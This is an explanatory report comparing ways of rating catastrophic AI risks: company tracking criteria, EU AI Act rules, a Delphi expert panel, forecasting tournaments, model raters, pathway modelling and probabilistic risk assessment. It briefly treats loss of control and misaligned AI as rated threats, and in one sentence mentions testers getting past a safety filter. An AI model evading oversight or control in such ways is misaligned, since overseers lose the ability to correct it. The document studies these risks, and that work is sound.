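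Under the strictest rule, the company misses almost seven threats it should track. If it requires only four criteria, it misses fewer than three, but more than half of the threats it tracks don't need tracking. Tracking a threat unnecessarily uses money and staff time, while missing a real one could lead to thousands of deaths, so a looser rule seems better as long as the company can afford the extra tests. Under the loosest rule, however, it would track about 41 threats and might give each very little attention.

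The case for strict criteria is stronger when a category can halt development, because a false alarm then does much more harm. A company could combine strict and looser rules by requiring all five criteria for full tracking and only three or four for research. OpenAI's research categories are similar but have no stated minimum, which may be why people can disagree about whether persuasion belongs among them.

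### Article 7 of the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. An annex lists these uses under eight areas. Article 7 lets the European Commission add a use to the list only if it falls within one of those areas and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed.

To judge the second condition, the Commission has to consider 11 criteria. The article sets no weights and no pass mark. Three of the criteria resemble dimensions of a threat rating:

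- For evidence of harm, the Commission considers how far the use has "already caused harm" or raised significant concerns. Documented allegations can be enough to show this.
- For irreversibility, it considers whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the technical solutions available.
- For mitigation, it considers whether existing EU law provides effective redress, leaving aside claims for damages, or effective measures to prevent or substantially reduce the risk.

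The Commission also considers the AI system's benefits, which neither company's screen does, and whether a person can override its decisions and people can opt out of them. A use with no documented harm could therefore still be added to the list because nobody could avoid or overrule it, whereas a rule that required every criterion to be met would exclude it.

Under the reversibility criterion in Article 7, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. Since Article 7 covers only those harms, the criterion hardly helps to rank one harmful use against another. A wrongly refused benefit that the state repays within a month and a wrongful deportation to a war zone would both be "not easily reversible". The rule does, however, stop companies from excusing violations of people's rights by promising to fix them later.

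The mitigation criterion is about law, so even a misuse filter that no attacker can get past would count only if EU law required it. Someone rating mitigation maturity would credit the filter either way, and might give a low rating to a law that nobody enforces.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission's proposal did not amend Article 7, so the article's criteria are probably unchanged, although Parliament and the member states revised the proposal before adopting it.

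### The EU's code of practice

Article 7 isn't designed for catastrophes, and a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't fit any of the eight areas. The Act deals with such dangers through separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can choose to meet those duties by following the code of practice published in July 2025.

The code lists two kinds of characteristics for identifying systemic risks. Three essential ones come from the Act's definition: the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and its effects can spread at scale. Six contributing characteristics also help developers recognise such a risk, but no set number is required. Two are "high velocity" and "difficult or impossible to reverse". The other four are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities, that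 it grows with the model's reach, that it can set off further harms, and that a few people or events could cause disproportionate damage.

Speed and irreversibility are separate entries, so an assessor can record that the attack on stock exchanges is fast but repairable. OpenAI's criterion combines the two, so an assessor using it can't record that difference.

The code also names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must assess manipulation whether or not it would meet criteria like OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that its *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how its practices align with the code and with Californian law. That framework covers harmful manipulation, so the company deals with the subject in one safety policy after concluding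 that it didn't belong in the other.

An open-ended list can accommodate a threat that is unusual in one respect, but its results are hard to predict, because two assessors could follow the rules and still weigh the same facts differently. Pass-or-fail criteria should be easier to check, since outsiders can ask which criterion a threat failed, but only if the company answers clearly. OpenAI gave a fuller answer for nuclear weapons than for persuasion, where it mostly referred back to its own definition of severe harm.

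### Whether the companies' criteria have changed

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not. On 18 August 2026, after warning that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. Axios described the plan as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating under the old version.

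The changes OpenAI announced are about safeguards. It wants to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, whereas the 2025 version concentrates on the safeguards needed before release, except for Critical models. OpenAI didn't mention the five criteria or the research categories in the announcement. In late September, it said it was "working on a framework" for its new safety-case practices, but didn't say whether this would be part of the rewrite.

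The April 2025 version was still in use on 27 October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI rated Terra, a model that operates desktop software, Critical in cybersecurity. It released the model to users on its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans with the protections it had built for Astra. CNA reported that OpenAI applied the same rating scale to GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have replaced the April 2025 version since then, so the five criteria still apply.

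In April 2026, Meta replaced its policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The original policy covered six outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. One outcome was a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. The new framework adds loss of control as a third area.

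A longer list of threats doesn't by itself show that Meta changed its four criteria, because a new threat can meet the same criteria once researchers have worked out how the harm would happen. Similarly, OpenAI could start tracking autonomous replication without changing its criteria if someone developed a detailed threat model and a good test for it.

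## Expert panels: who assigns the ratings and how far they agree

OpenAI's staff judge whether a threat meets the company's five criteria. An alternative is to ask many outside experts and combine their answers, as Saeri and colleagues did in their Delphi study. Its main finding was that 18 of 24 AI risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new defences. How alarming this finding is depends on who answered, how they interpreted the scale and how the researchers averaged their answers.

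### How the panel produced its ratings

The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the first, experts rated the risks and could explain their reasons. Before each later round, the researchers showed them histograms of the panel's answers and the anonymized comments. Anonymity is meant to let experts learn from one another without deferring to the most famous panelists.

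To rate severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, they went by whichever reached the highest level. MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the question the experts were asked.

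They did this twice, once for "business as usual", with no new defences, and once for "pragmatic mitigations". The researchers described the second scenario only briefly because a specific budget might have anchored people's answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

Mean severity combines the five percentages into one number. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert assigns 20% to negligible, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic. Multiplying each percentage by its severity level (1 to 5) and adding the results gives 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

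### Who the experts were

Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other participants came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Of those who gave background information, 79% were from Europe or North America and 45% worked at universities. Only nine participants worked for frontier AI companies.

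Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. The survey's design adds to this bias because each expert rated only the risks in their own field. For example, a biologist who has spent ten years on engineered viruses probably thinks they are more dangerous than most biologists do.

It also means that different people rated different risks, with 163 raters for lack of transparency and 34 for environmental harm. If specialists in every field exaggerate, the probabilities are too high. The ranking is still right if they all exaggerate equally, but not if specialists in environmental harm exaggerate more than the others.

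Of the 272 experts, 58 (21%) didn't complete all three rounds. If sceptics were more likely to drop out, the final averages are too high. The paper's main text doesn't compare those who left with those who stayed, or give the change in averages between rounds, but the data are public, so others could check.

The written comments show that some experts changed their minds. One raised the education sector's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other experts' reasons. Another kept rating governments and regulators "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for crimes. The survey form already contained each expert's earlier answers, so leaving them unchanged was the easiest option. An unchanged rating could therefore reflect either a considered view or haste.

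### What they found

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The intervals are 95% intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
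| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another. With mitigations, five risks stay above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks falls below 5%.

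The top five differ by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. The intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right. A panel that shared one mistaken assumption could have a very narrow interval. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so a second panel recruited the same way might well have left it off the list of 18.

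Mitigations lowered mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, but it's unclear from the study whether those risks are easier to reduce or just had further to fall. Comparing proportional reductions helps a little. The chance fell by 58% for competitive dynamics and 39% for power centralisation, so the experts seem to think ordinary policy works better against competitive dynamics.

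The interactive chart on MIT's *Severity Rankings* describes its bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", but experts could split 100 points across the severity levels. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average number of points they gave to the top level. Every expert might have given it about 21 points, or about a fifth of them might have given it all 100 and the rest none.

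### The same mean with a different worst case

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, yet their chances of catastrophe are 21.5% and 16.6%. The gap can be much wider than that. Both of these invented threats have a mean of 3.5:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat E | 5% | 10% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| Threat F | 0% | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |

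E is four times as likely as F to end in catastrophe. If a substantial event kills 10 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one a million, E has about 203,000 expected deaths and F about 54,500. This difference is lost in the mean because the step from severe to catastrophic counts no more than the step from negligible to minor, a common problem with arithmetic on ordered levels.

MIT FutureTech also plots each risk's mean severity against its chance of causing substantial or worse harm, and says the risks in the top right corner need immediate attention. On that chart F would be above E, at 95% against 85%, though F would kill far fewer people. Both axes are also calculated from the same five percentages, so a high score on one isn't independent evidence for a high score on the other. For catastrophic threats, the chance of harm at the top severity level is more useful.

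### What the raters counted as a catastrophe

The anchor for the top level is a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It doesn't specify whether the money has to be lost in one disaster or can add up over the five years, and several comments suggest that experts assumed it can add up. One expert on cyberattacks used a threshold of $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years, and wrote that attacks involving AI already far exceed it. A comment on AI scams made the same claim.

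On that reading the catastrophe is already under way, so there is nothing left to forecast, while on the other it would take a single enormous attack. Averaging the two kinds of answer gives a number that reflects neither view. For example, if 10 of the 84 experts who rated weapons and cyberattacks were certain of a catastrophe and the other 74 gave it 10% on average, the mean would be 20.7%, almost exactly what the study reports.

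Unemployment has a similar problem. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Nobody knows how many others reasoned this way, but inequality and unemployment is one of the five risks that stay above 10% with mitigations, at 11%. Few of the raters probably had a million deaths in mind, though a reader might assume they did.

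The same panellist asked where to put a loss that falls in the scale's gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers created the gap after a pilot test with six experts, when they raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. They decided against adding a sixth level to fill it because that would have made the survey more tiring. An expert who saw a 15% chance of a $50 billion loss therefore had to round the loss up or down, which alone would change their estimated probability of catastrophe by 15 percentage points.

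Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the anchors could move some risks across the 10% line. A few raters changing their answers could do the same. False information averaged 12.8% across 71 raters, and would have fallen just below 10% if two of them had put the chance of catastrophe at 0% instead of 100%. Environmental harm had 34 raters, and would have dropped out of the final five if one of them had answered 10% instead of 100%. It isn't known whether anyone gave answers that extreme.

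The 10% line is only a reference level, chosen to make 24 distributions easier to compare. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, claims that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. The paper's examples are American guidelines for dams, which deal with the failure of particular structures and the people downstream. A 10% chance of a million deaths would surely be intolerable by that standard, but it is much less clear that a 10% chance of $100 billion in lost wages would be.

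### What 18 separate chances add up to

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Using the reported figures for the top five, 10% for the other thirteen and 5% for the six risks outside this group gives about 93%. Hardly anyone who studies AI risk would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 that high if they took "catastrophe" to mean mass deaths.

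Saeri and colleagues caution against this calculation. They never asked about the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. Correlation makes an enormous difference, even with each risk held at exactly 10%:

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 1.8 |
| A 20% chance of a bad future in which each risk has a 50% chance, and no chance otherwise | 20% | 1.8 |
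| All happen together or none do | 10% | 1.8 |

Whatever the correlation between the risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one, so the panel's averages imply at least 21.5%. They give no useful upper limit, because the individual chances add up to far more than 100%. The expected number of catastrophes doesn't depend on the correlation either. It is the sum of the chances, which is about 2.5 across all 24 risks if those without a reported figure are at their minimum.

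The average of 2.5 catastrophes in five years is less implausible than it sounds because a single event can count several times. Suppose a company rushes out a model under pressure from a rival, regulators fail to stop it, and a terrorist group uses it to make a pathogen that causes a pandemic. That pandemic would count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

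The experts handled this overlap in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because the damage shows up under other risks. Both approaches are defensible, but their ratings shouldn't be combined in one ranking, since the first counts a disaster under every risk that helped cause it and the second counts it only under the risk where the damage appears.

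The correlation also determines how much reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would tell us about the estimates. If the 18 risks were independent, five years without a catastrophe would have only a 15% chance, so it would be fairly strong evidence that the estimates were too high. In the second row, it would have an 80% chance and would be very little evidence. The panel would have been much easier to check if the survey had also asked for the chance that at least one of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe.

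### How far the experts agreed

The panel disagreed most sharply about how many points to give the catastrophic level, the rating that matters most here, even though experts' mean severity scores clustered around "substantial". Disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record, such as misaligned AI and power centralisation, than for those with one, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues set no threshold for consensus on severity, because the usual thresholds don't suit answers spread over several levels.

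They did set a threshold for consensus on the other questions, which asked how vulnerable each group is to a risk and how responsible it is for dealing with it. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one level of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it (the supplement gives 50% instead of 60%). The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable".

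Part of that contrast comes from how medians work. The median can be at the top of a five-point scale only if more than half of the ratings are there, so the second condition is already met or nearly met. A median of 3 doesn't require this, since a third of raters could choose 3 while the others split evenly above and below. The first condition has the opposite effect, because a top rating has a neighbour on only one side. Experts probably do agree more about extreme cases, but the difference is smaller than the figures of 81% and 14% suggest.

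More evidence would settle some of these disagreements, such as the factual question of how exposed banks are to AI fraud. But whether a company that rents out computing power shares the blame for what its customers do is a moral and legal question, and a fourth round wouldn't have resolved it.

The ranking also changes with the question. All 272 experts could name up to three risks that worried them most, including ones outside their field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Competitive dynamics, which tied for first place on mean severity, wasn't among the top five, while overreliance on AI was 8th on this list and 20th on severity. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top risk had only about twice the support expected by chance.

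### Forecasting tournaments as a check

The Delphi experts knew their subject but had no record of accurate forecasts, which take a different skill. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters, who did have such a record. Participants debated one another and gave probabilities for various disasters.

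| Panel | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | 21.5% |
| Tournament | Chance that AI causes about 800 million deaths by 2030 | 0.01% (superforecasters) to 0.35% (AI experts) |
| Tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% (superforecasters) to 3% (AI experts) |

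The first two answers differ by a factor of at least 60 but don't contradict each other, because the tournament's threshold for deaths is about 800 times as high and financial losses alone can't meet it. Converting one answer into the other requires knowing how much rarer a disaster with 800 million deaths is than one with a million. The institute's more recent panel on AGI, whose median date was 2050, doesn't help with this because it was about when AGI will arrive, not what harm it will do.

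Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. But the Metaculus question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is a far lower threshold than theirs for deaths and a higher one for money. An order of magnitude is also a very lenient standard, since anything from about 2% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 21.5%.

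The comparison within the tournament is more informative, because both groups answered identical questions. The experts' estimate was 35 times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe by 2030 and about eight times for extinction. If the Delphi panel leaned the same way as the experts, its percentages could be much too high. But the superforecasters aren't a neutral standard, because they underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did and nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes.

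Discussion doesn't reliably reduce disagreement. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Rosenberg and colleagues paired people who were worried about AI with sceptics, 22 people in total, and had them spend weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Averaging their estimates would give about 10%, which is close to neither group's view and would depend almost entirely on how many of each the organisers had invited.

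Panels can still earn some trust by making accurate forecasts that can be checked soon. A panel that rates cyberattacks could also forecast how many hospitals will shut down because of one next year. Readers would have reason to discount the ratings of panelists who forecast badly, though those who forecast well may not be better at judging extinction.

### Agreement between people who score software flaws

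Catastrophes that haven't happened are very hard to rate. Software flaws are much easier, because the flaw exists, the rater can read a description of it, and the scoring system, CVSS, has detailed instructions, but raters still disagree about them. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder and colleagues had 196 CVSS users score common types of flaw and found that they applied several of the ratings inconsistently. When 59 people scored the same flaws again later, 68% of them gave different severity ratings than they had the first time.

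Raters may disagree with one another because they have different information or values, but changes in one person's ratings of the same threat help show how much of a rating is noise. The Delphi study can't be used to measure this noise because its experts saw their earlier answers when they returned. A scheme for rating AI threats could measure it with little extra work by having some raters rate a few of the same threats again two months later on a blank form. If a typical rater's answer moves by a full level, a difference of 0.05 between two threats gives a funder no basis for ranking one above the other.

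Most of the CVSS users knew about these problems and still found the system useful, which is reasonable because a noisy score can separate a trivial flaw from a critical one. The average of many scores is also steadier than any single score, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share, such as misreading an ambiguous anchor in the same way.

### Language models as raters

In the Delphi study, language models summarised the experts' comments, and panellists read those summaries before revising their ratings. The summary on misaligned AI, for example, included the judgement that "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic mitigations, which could sway an undecided reader. Panellists could also read every comment in full, and at least one disputed a point in the summary. But if the summaries were slightly alarmist, every panellist would have been exposed to the same bias.

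Some projects use a model to assign the ratings. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses one to classify reported incidents and estimate the severity of their harm. A model can work through thousands of reports in an afternoon and apply the same instructions to each. Rating past incidents suits a model better than forecasting does, because the harm has already happened and a person can check the answer against the report.

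A model can agree with people at a high rate and still rate incidents badly. Suppose 90% of incidents are minor and 10% are serious. A model that labels everything minor will agree with a careful human rater 90% of the time and miss every serious case. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 82% of incidents (0.9² + 0.1²). A useful test would therefore report results for serious incidents separately and correct the overall agreement rate for chance.

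Asking one model the same question many times is no substitute for a panel either. A model that gives the same answer 272 times is more consistent than most CVSS users were, but it is still one rater. Models from different companies share much of their training text, so their errors may be related too. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion relied on AI agents for much of their reading and found them often unreliable, even when the agents had the evidence. For now, it is safer to have a model sort the reports and people rate the ones that might be serious, along with a random sample of the rest to find out what the model is missing.

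## What checklists leave out and what other methods add

Better raters would remove some errors from a threat checklist, but others come from its format. A checklist has one row per threat, so someone has to decide which threats get a row, where one threat ends and the next begins, and what each rating level means. Those decisions can change the result as much as the ratings do.

### Threats that make each other worse

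A checklist that scores each threat separately leaves out the added harm when threats are combined. Suppose a cyberattack that closes a country's hospitals for a month would kill 500 people, and an engineered virus would kill 20,000 if the hospitals were open and 100,000 if they were closed. If each attack has a 5% chance of happening within five years, raters who score them separately get 25 expected deaths for the cyberattack and 1,000 for the virus. But if the group releasing the virus also carried out the cyberattack in half of those cases, expected deaths from the virus alone would rise to 3,000.

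Adding a row for every combination of risks soon becomes impractical. The 24 risks in the Delphi study form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. Raters could add only the combinations that worry them, but they would leave out any they didn't think of. In an example from Chin, a race to develop AI ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to hack an autonomous weapons system. This scenario combines at least three threats that most lists treat separately.

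### Threats that aren't on the list

When budgets are set, leaving a threat off a checklist has the same effect as giving it the lowest rating. Chin's six catastrophic risks, for example, don't include harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess. Chin doesn't claim that the six are complete, but readers may assume they are. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) repeat an earlier warning that lists of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. They also find that company policies concentrate on what a model can do and pay less attention to how people set it up and what it has access to. An agent with a company's bank passwords, for instance, is more dangerous than a chatbot running on the same model.

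Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many were caught both times. The same method can estimate how many threats a list leaves out. Two teams write lists without consulting each other. If one team names 20 threats, the other names 15 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. That estimate is probably too low, because people who read the same papers tend to overlook the same things.

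### How finely to divide threats

A scheme might take up any threat with at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Its designers could list AI-assisted attacks on essential services as one threat or as three.

| Entry | Chance within five years | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the power grid | 5% | No |
| Attack on the water supply | 5% | No |
| Attack on hospitals | 5% | No |
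| Attack on any of the three | 14.3% | Yes |

A long list of narrow threats can therefore hide a danger that a short list would show. The last row assumes the three attacks are independent (1 − 0.95³), and the difference shrinks if they tend to happen together.

Merging threats has the opposite problem, because a single row for "AI causes a catastrophe" would pass almost any cut-off but be too broad to help anyone decide what to do. A reasonable compromise is to separate threats that need different defences, then apply the cut-off to the group as well as to each threat in it.

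### Raters with a stake in the result

A company that thinks its model could cause $150 billion in losses can keep the threat out of the top level, without lying about the model, by setting that level's threshold at $200 billion. Ziosi and colleagues note that organisations have an incentive to game categories and thresholds to reduce their regulatory burden.

*Risk Tiers* (2025), by Caputo, Campos and colleagues, came out of an expert meeting at Oxford. They expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most capable systems, which also carry the most risk. They think governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than companies alone.

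Outside raters help only if they are independent. According to research that Ziosi and colleagues cite, many early audits described as external were hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope and in some cases could stop the auditor from publishing bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating auditors between companies from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. These would help with any method of assessment, because people can manipulate probability estimates as well as the anchors on a rating scale.

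### Following one threat along its pathway

Pathway modelling describes how a threat turns into harm. Chin's version starts with a hazard, such as a model with biological capabilities, then names the event that releases the danger and the consequences. The modeller picks one scenario, draws it as a flowchart and marks where defences could act. Seven descriptive dimensions accompany the flowchart:

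| Dimension | What it describes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to do harm | Intentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent |
| Entity | Whether people or AI systems cause the harm | People |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it | One |
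| Linearity | Whether it follows a simple chain or involves feedback loops | Linear |
| Reach | Whether it mostly stays with those involved or spills over to others | Stays with those involved |
| Order | Whether it is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one | Direct |

These dimensions suggest what kind of defence to look for, though they don't rank threats. If the harm is intentional, for example, a developer can check who its customers are. If several agents cause it by interacting, someone needs to map the interactions. The labels are subjective, as Chin acknowledges, and a few are puzzling. The harm from a biological attack is labelled "stays with those involved", which is hard to defend because most victims have nothing to do with making the weapon. Gradual loss of control is given "variable" competency in the paper's discussion but is labelled "competent" in its summary.

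Chin's biological scenario, in which a malicious group uses an AI design tool to design, produce and release a pathogen, shows why the pathway matters. Chin gives no probabilities, so the ones below are invented, and two of the steps are additions to Chin's scenario. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds within five years if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Defence that acts here |
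|---|---|---|---|
| A group decides to try | 20% | 20% | Police and intelligence work |
| It finds a workable design | 5% | 40% | Limits on what AI tools can do or will answer |
| It obtains the DNA | 50% | 50% | Screening of orders |
| It produces the virus | 10% | 20% | Limits on AI help with laboratory work |
| It releases the virus, which spreads widely | 50% | 50% | Early detection and vaccines |
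| All five steps | 0.025% | 0.4% | |

In this example, AI makes the attack 16 times as likely by helping with only two of the five steps. A four-dimension profile might describe the threat as hard to reverse, supported by evidence from capability tests, one to five years away and partly defended against. The profile would be the same if AI helped only with obtaining DNA, but a funder would then want a different defence.

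The pathway also shows that a defence can work at a different step from the one AI helps with. If better screening cut the chance of obtaining the DNA from 50% to 5%, the total would fall to 0.04%, even though AI would still help with the design. Screening would work even against a group that used a freely downloadable model with no misuse filter. But the modeller also has to draw a branch for suppliers that don't screen. Each of Chin's diagrams follows one scenario, so their most likely fault is a missing branch.

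Some pathways are hard to defend against near the start. In Chin's scenario for gradual loss of control, AI takes over paid work until people can no longer support themselves. The hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want, so most defences have to come later, in how society adopts AI and whether it meets people's basic needs.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers began using probabilistic risk assessment widely during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear industry later adopted it. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and combine the failure rates of the parts involved. A neural network doesn't have separate parts with known failure rates, so Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, changed the method. Their assessors start with a description of the AI system, its safeguards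 and any test results, then work through a spreadsheet:

1. They go through a structured list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect.
2. For each item, they consider what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level and everything else stayed the same.
3. They write scenarios as chains of events and estimate the chance of each step.
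4. They rate each outcome's severity from 1 to 6 and its likelihood from 0 to 8. The top likelihood band covers odds from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the bottom one is for anything rarer than one in a trillion.
5. A table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The spreadsheet then produces a report card with the highest risk level in each group of items, a matrix of scenario counts by severity and likelihood, and a log of the assessors' reasons.

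This method addresses some of the checklist's weaknesses. Because assessors start from features of the system instead of a list of known threats, they have a better chance of finding a threat that nobody has named. In the more thorough versions, they also examine pairs of features. Assessors can also use evidence from other methods to assess specific steps in a chain. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that result is partial evidence for one step.

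The most serious mistake is treating connected steps as unrelated. Suppose one group in ten is skilled. Skilled groups succeed at design 90% of the time and at production 90% of the time, while the others succeed at each only 1% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 9.9%, and multiplying the two averages gives about 1%. But the groups that manage the design are mostly the skilled ones, so the true chance that a group succeeds at both is about 8%. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider such dependencies. An assessor who forgets will underestimate the chance in this example by a factor of eight, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the error.

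Taking the highest risk level in each group keeps a bad scenario from disappearing into an average, but it brings back the division problem, because splitting a scenario could lower the result. A 14.3% chance of an attack on essential services is in the top likelihood band, while three separate chances of 5% are all below it. Readers could spot the split by checking the matrix of scenarios, which would show all three.

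Teams also discuss large disagreements and then keep the highest remaining estimate, to avoid underrating a risk. This makes larger teams more likely to overrate one. If each assessor has a 10% chance of rating a scenario one level too high and discussion doesn't correct the error, a team of three will overrate it 27% of the time and a team of ten 65% of the time.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their method's results may not be perfectly reproducible, that a thorough assessment can take too long for urgent decisions, and that the examples in the spreadsheet may anchor assessors' thinking. They chose to cover many threats roughly instead of a few precisely, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". The spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, so the method's benefits were still mostly theoretical.

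### SaferAI's quantitative models

SaferAI, which also scored companies' safety policies, has gone further towards quantifying risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, modellers choose representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, and estimate how often the harm would happen without AI. They then use benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each number, and combine the estimates statistically. SaferAI has applied this method to nine cybersecurity risks.

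Ziosi and colleagues give a simple ransomware example, in which criminals use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages to small businesses. Invented figures for 100 criminal groups show how such a model works:

| | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 40 | 25 to 60 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 8% | 6% to 10% |
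| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total loss per year | $20 million | $64 million | $30 million to $120 million |

The best guess is that AI adds $44 million a year to ransomware losses. A checklist would show only that ransomware is common and somewhat damaging, but a security agency could use this model to compare defences. For example, halving the success rate of AI-assisted attacks would save $32 million a year, and the agency could weigh that saving against the cost of better email filters.

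But the added loss could be anywhere from $10 million to $100 million. This range is tenfold, even though neither uncertain input varies by more than a factor of 2.4, because the modeller multiplies the inputs and then subtracts the baseline. Ransomware is also a favourable case, since criminals have used it for years and victims can count their losses, whereas for a threat with no history even the baseline would be a guess.

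The link from benchmarks to real attacks is also weak. If a model's score on hacking puzzles rises from 60% to 90%, someone still has to judge how that changes the 8% success rate in the table. The success rate is therefore partly an opinion, though readers who see a benchmark among the inputs may take it for a measurement.

### Limits on acceptable risk

None of these methods determines how much risk is too much. Other industries set explicit limits. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

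*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early and detailed case for similar limits on AI. A limit might specify how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, the paper recommends using such limits mainly to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test.

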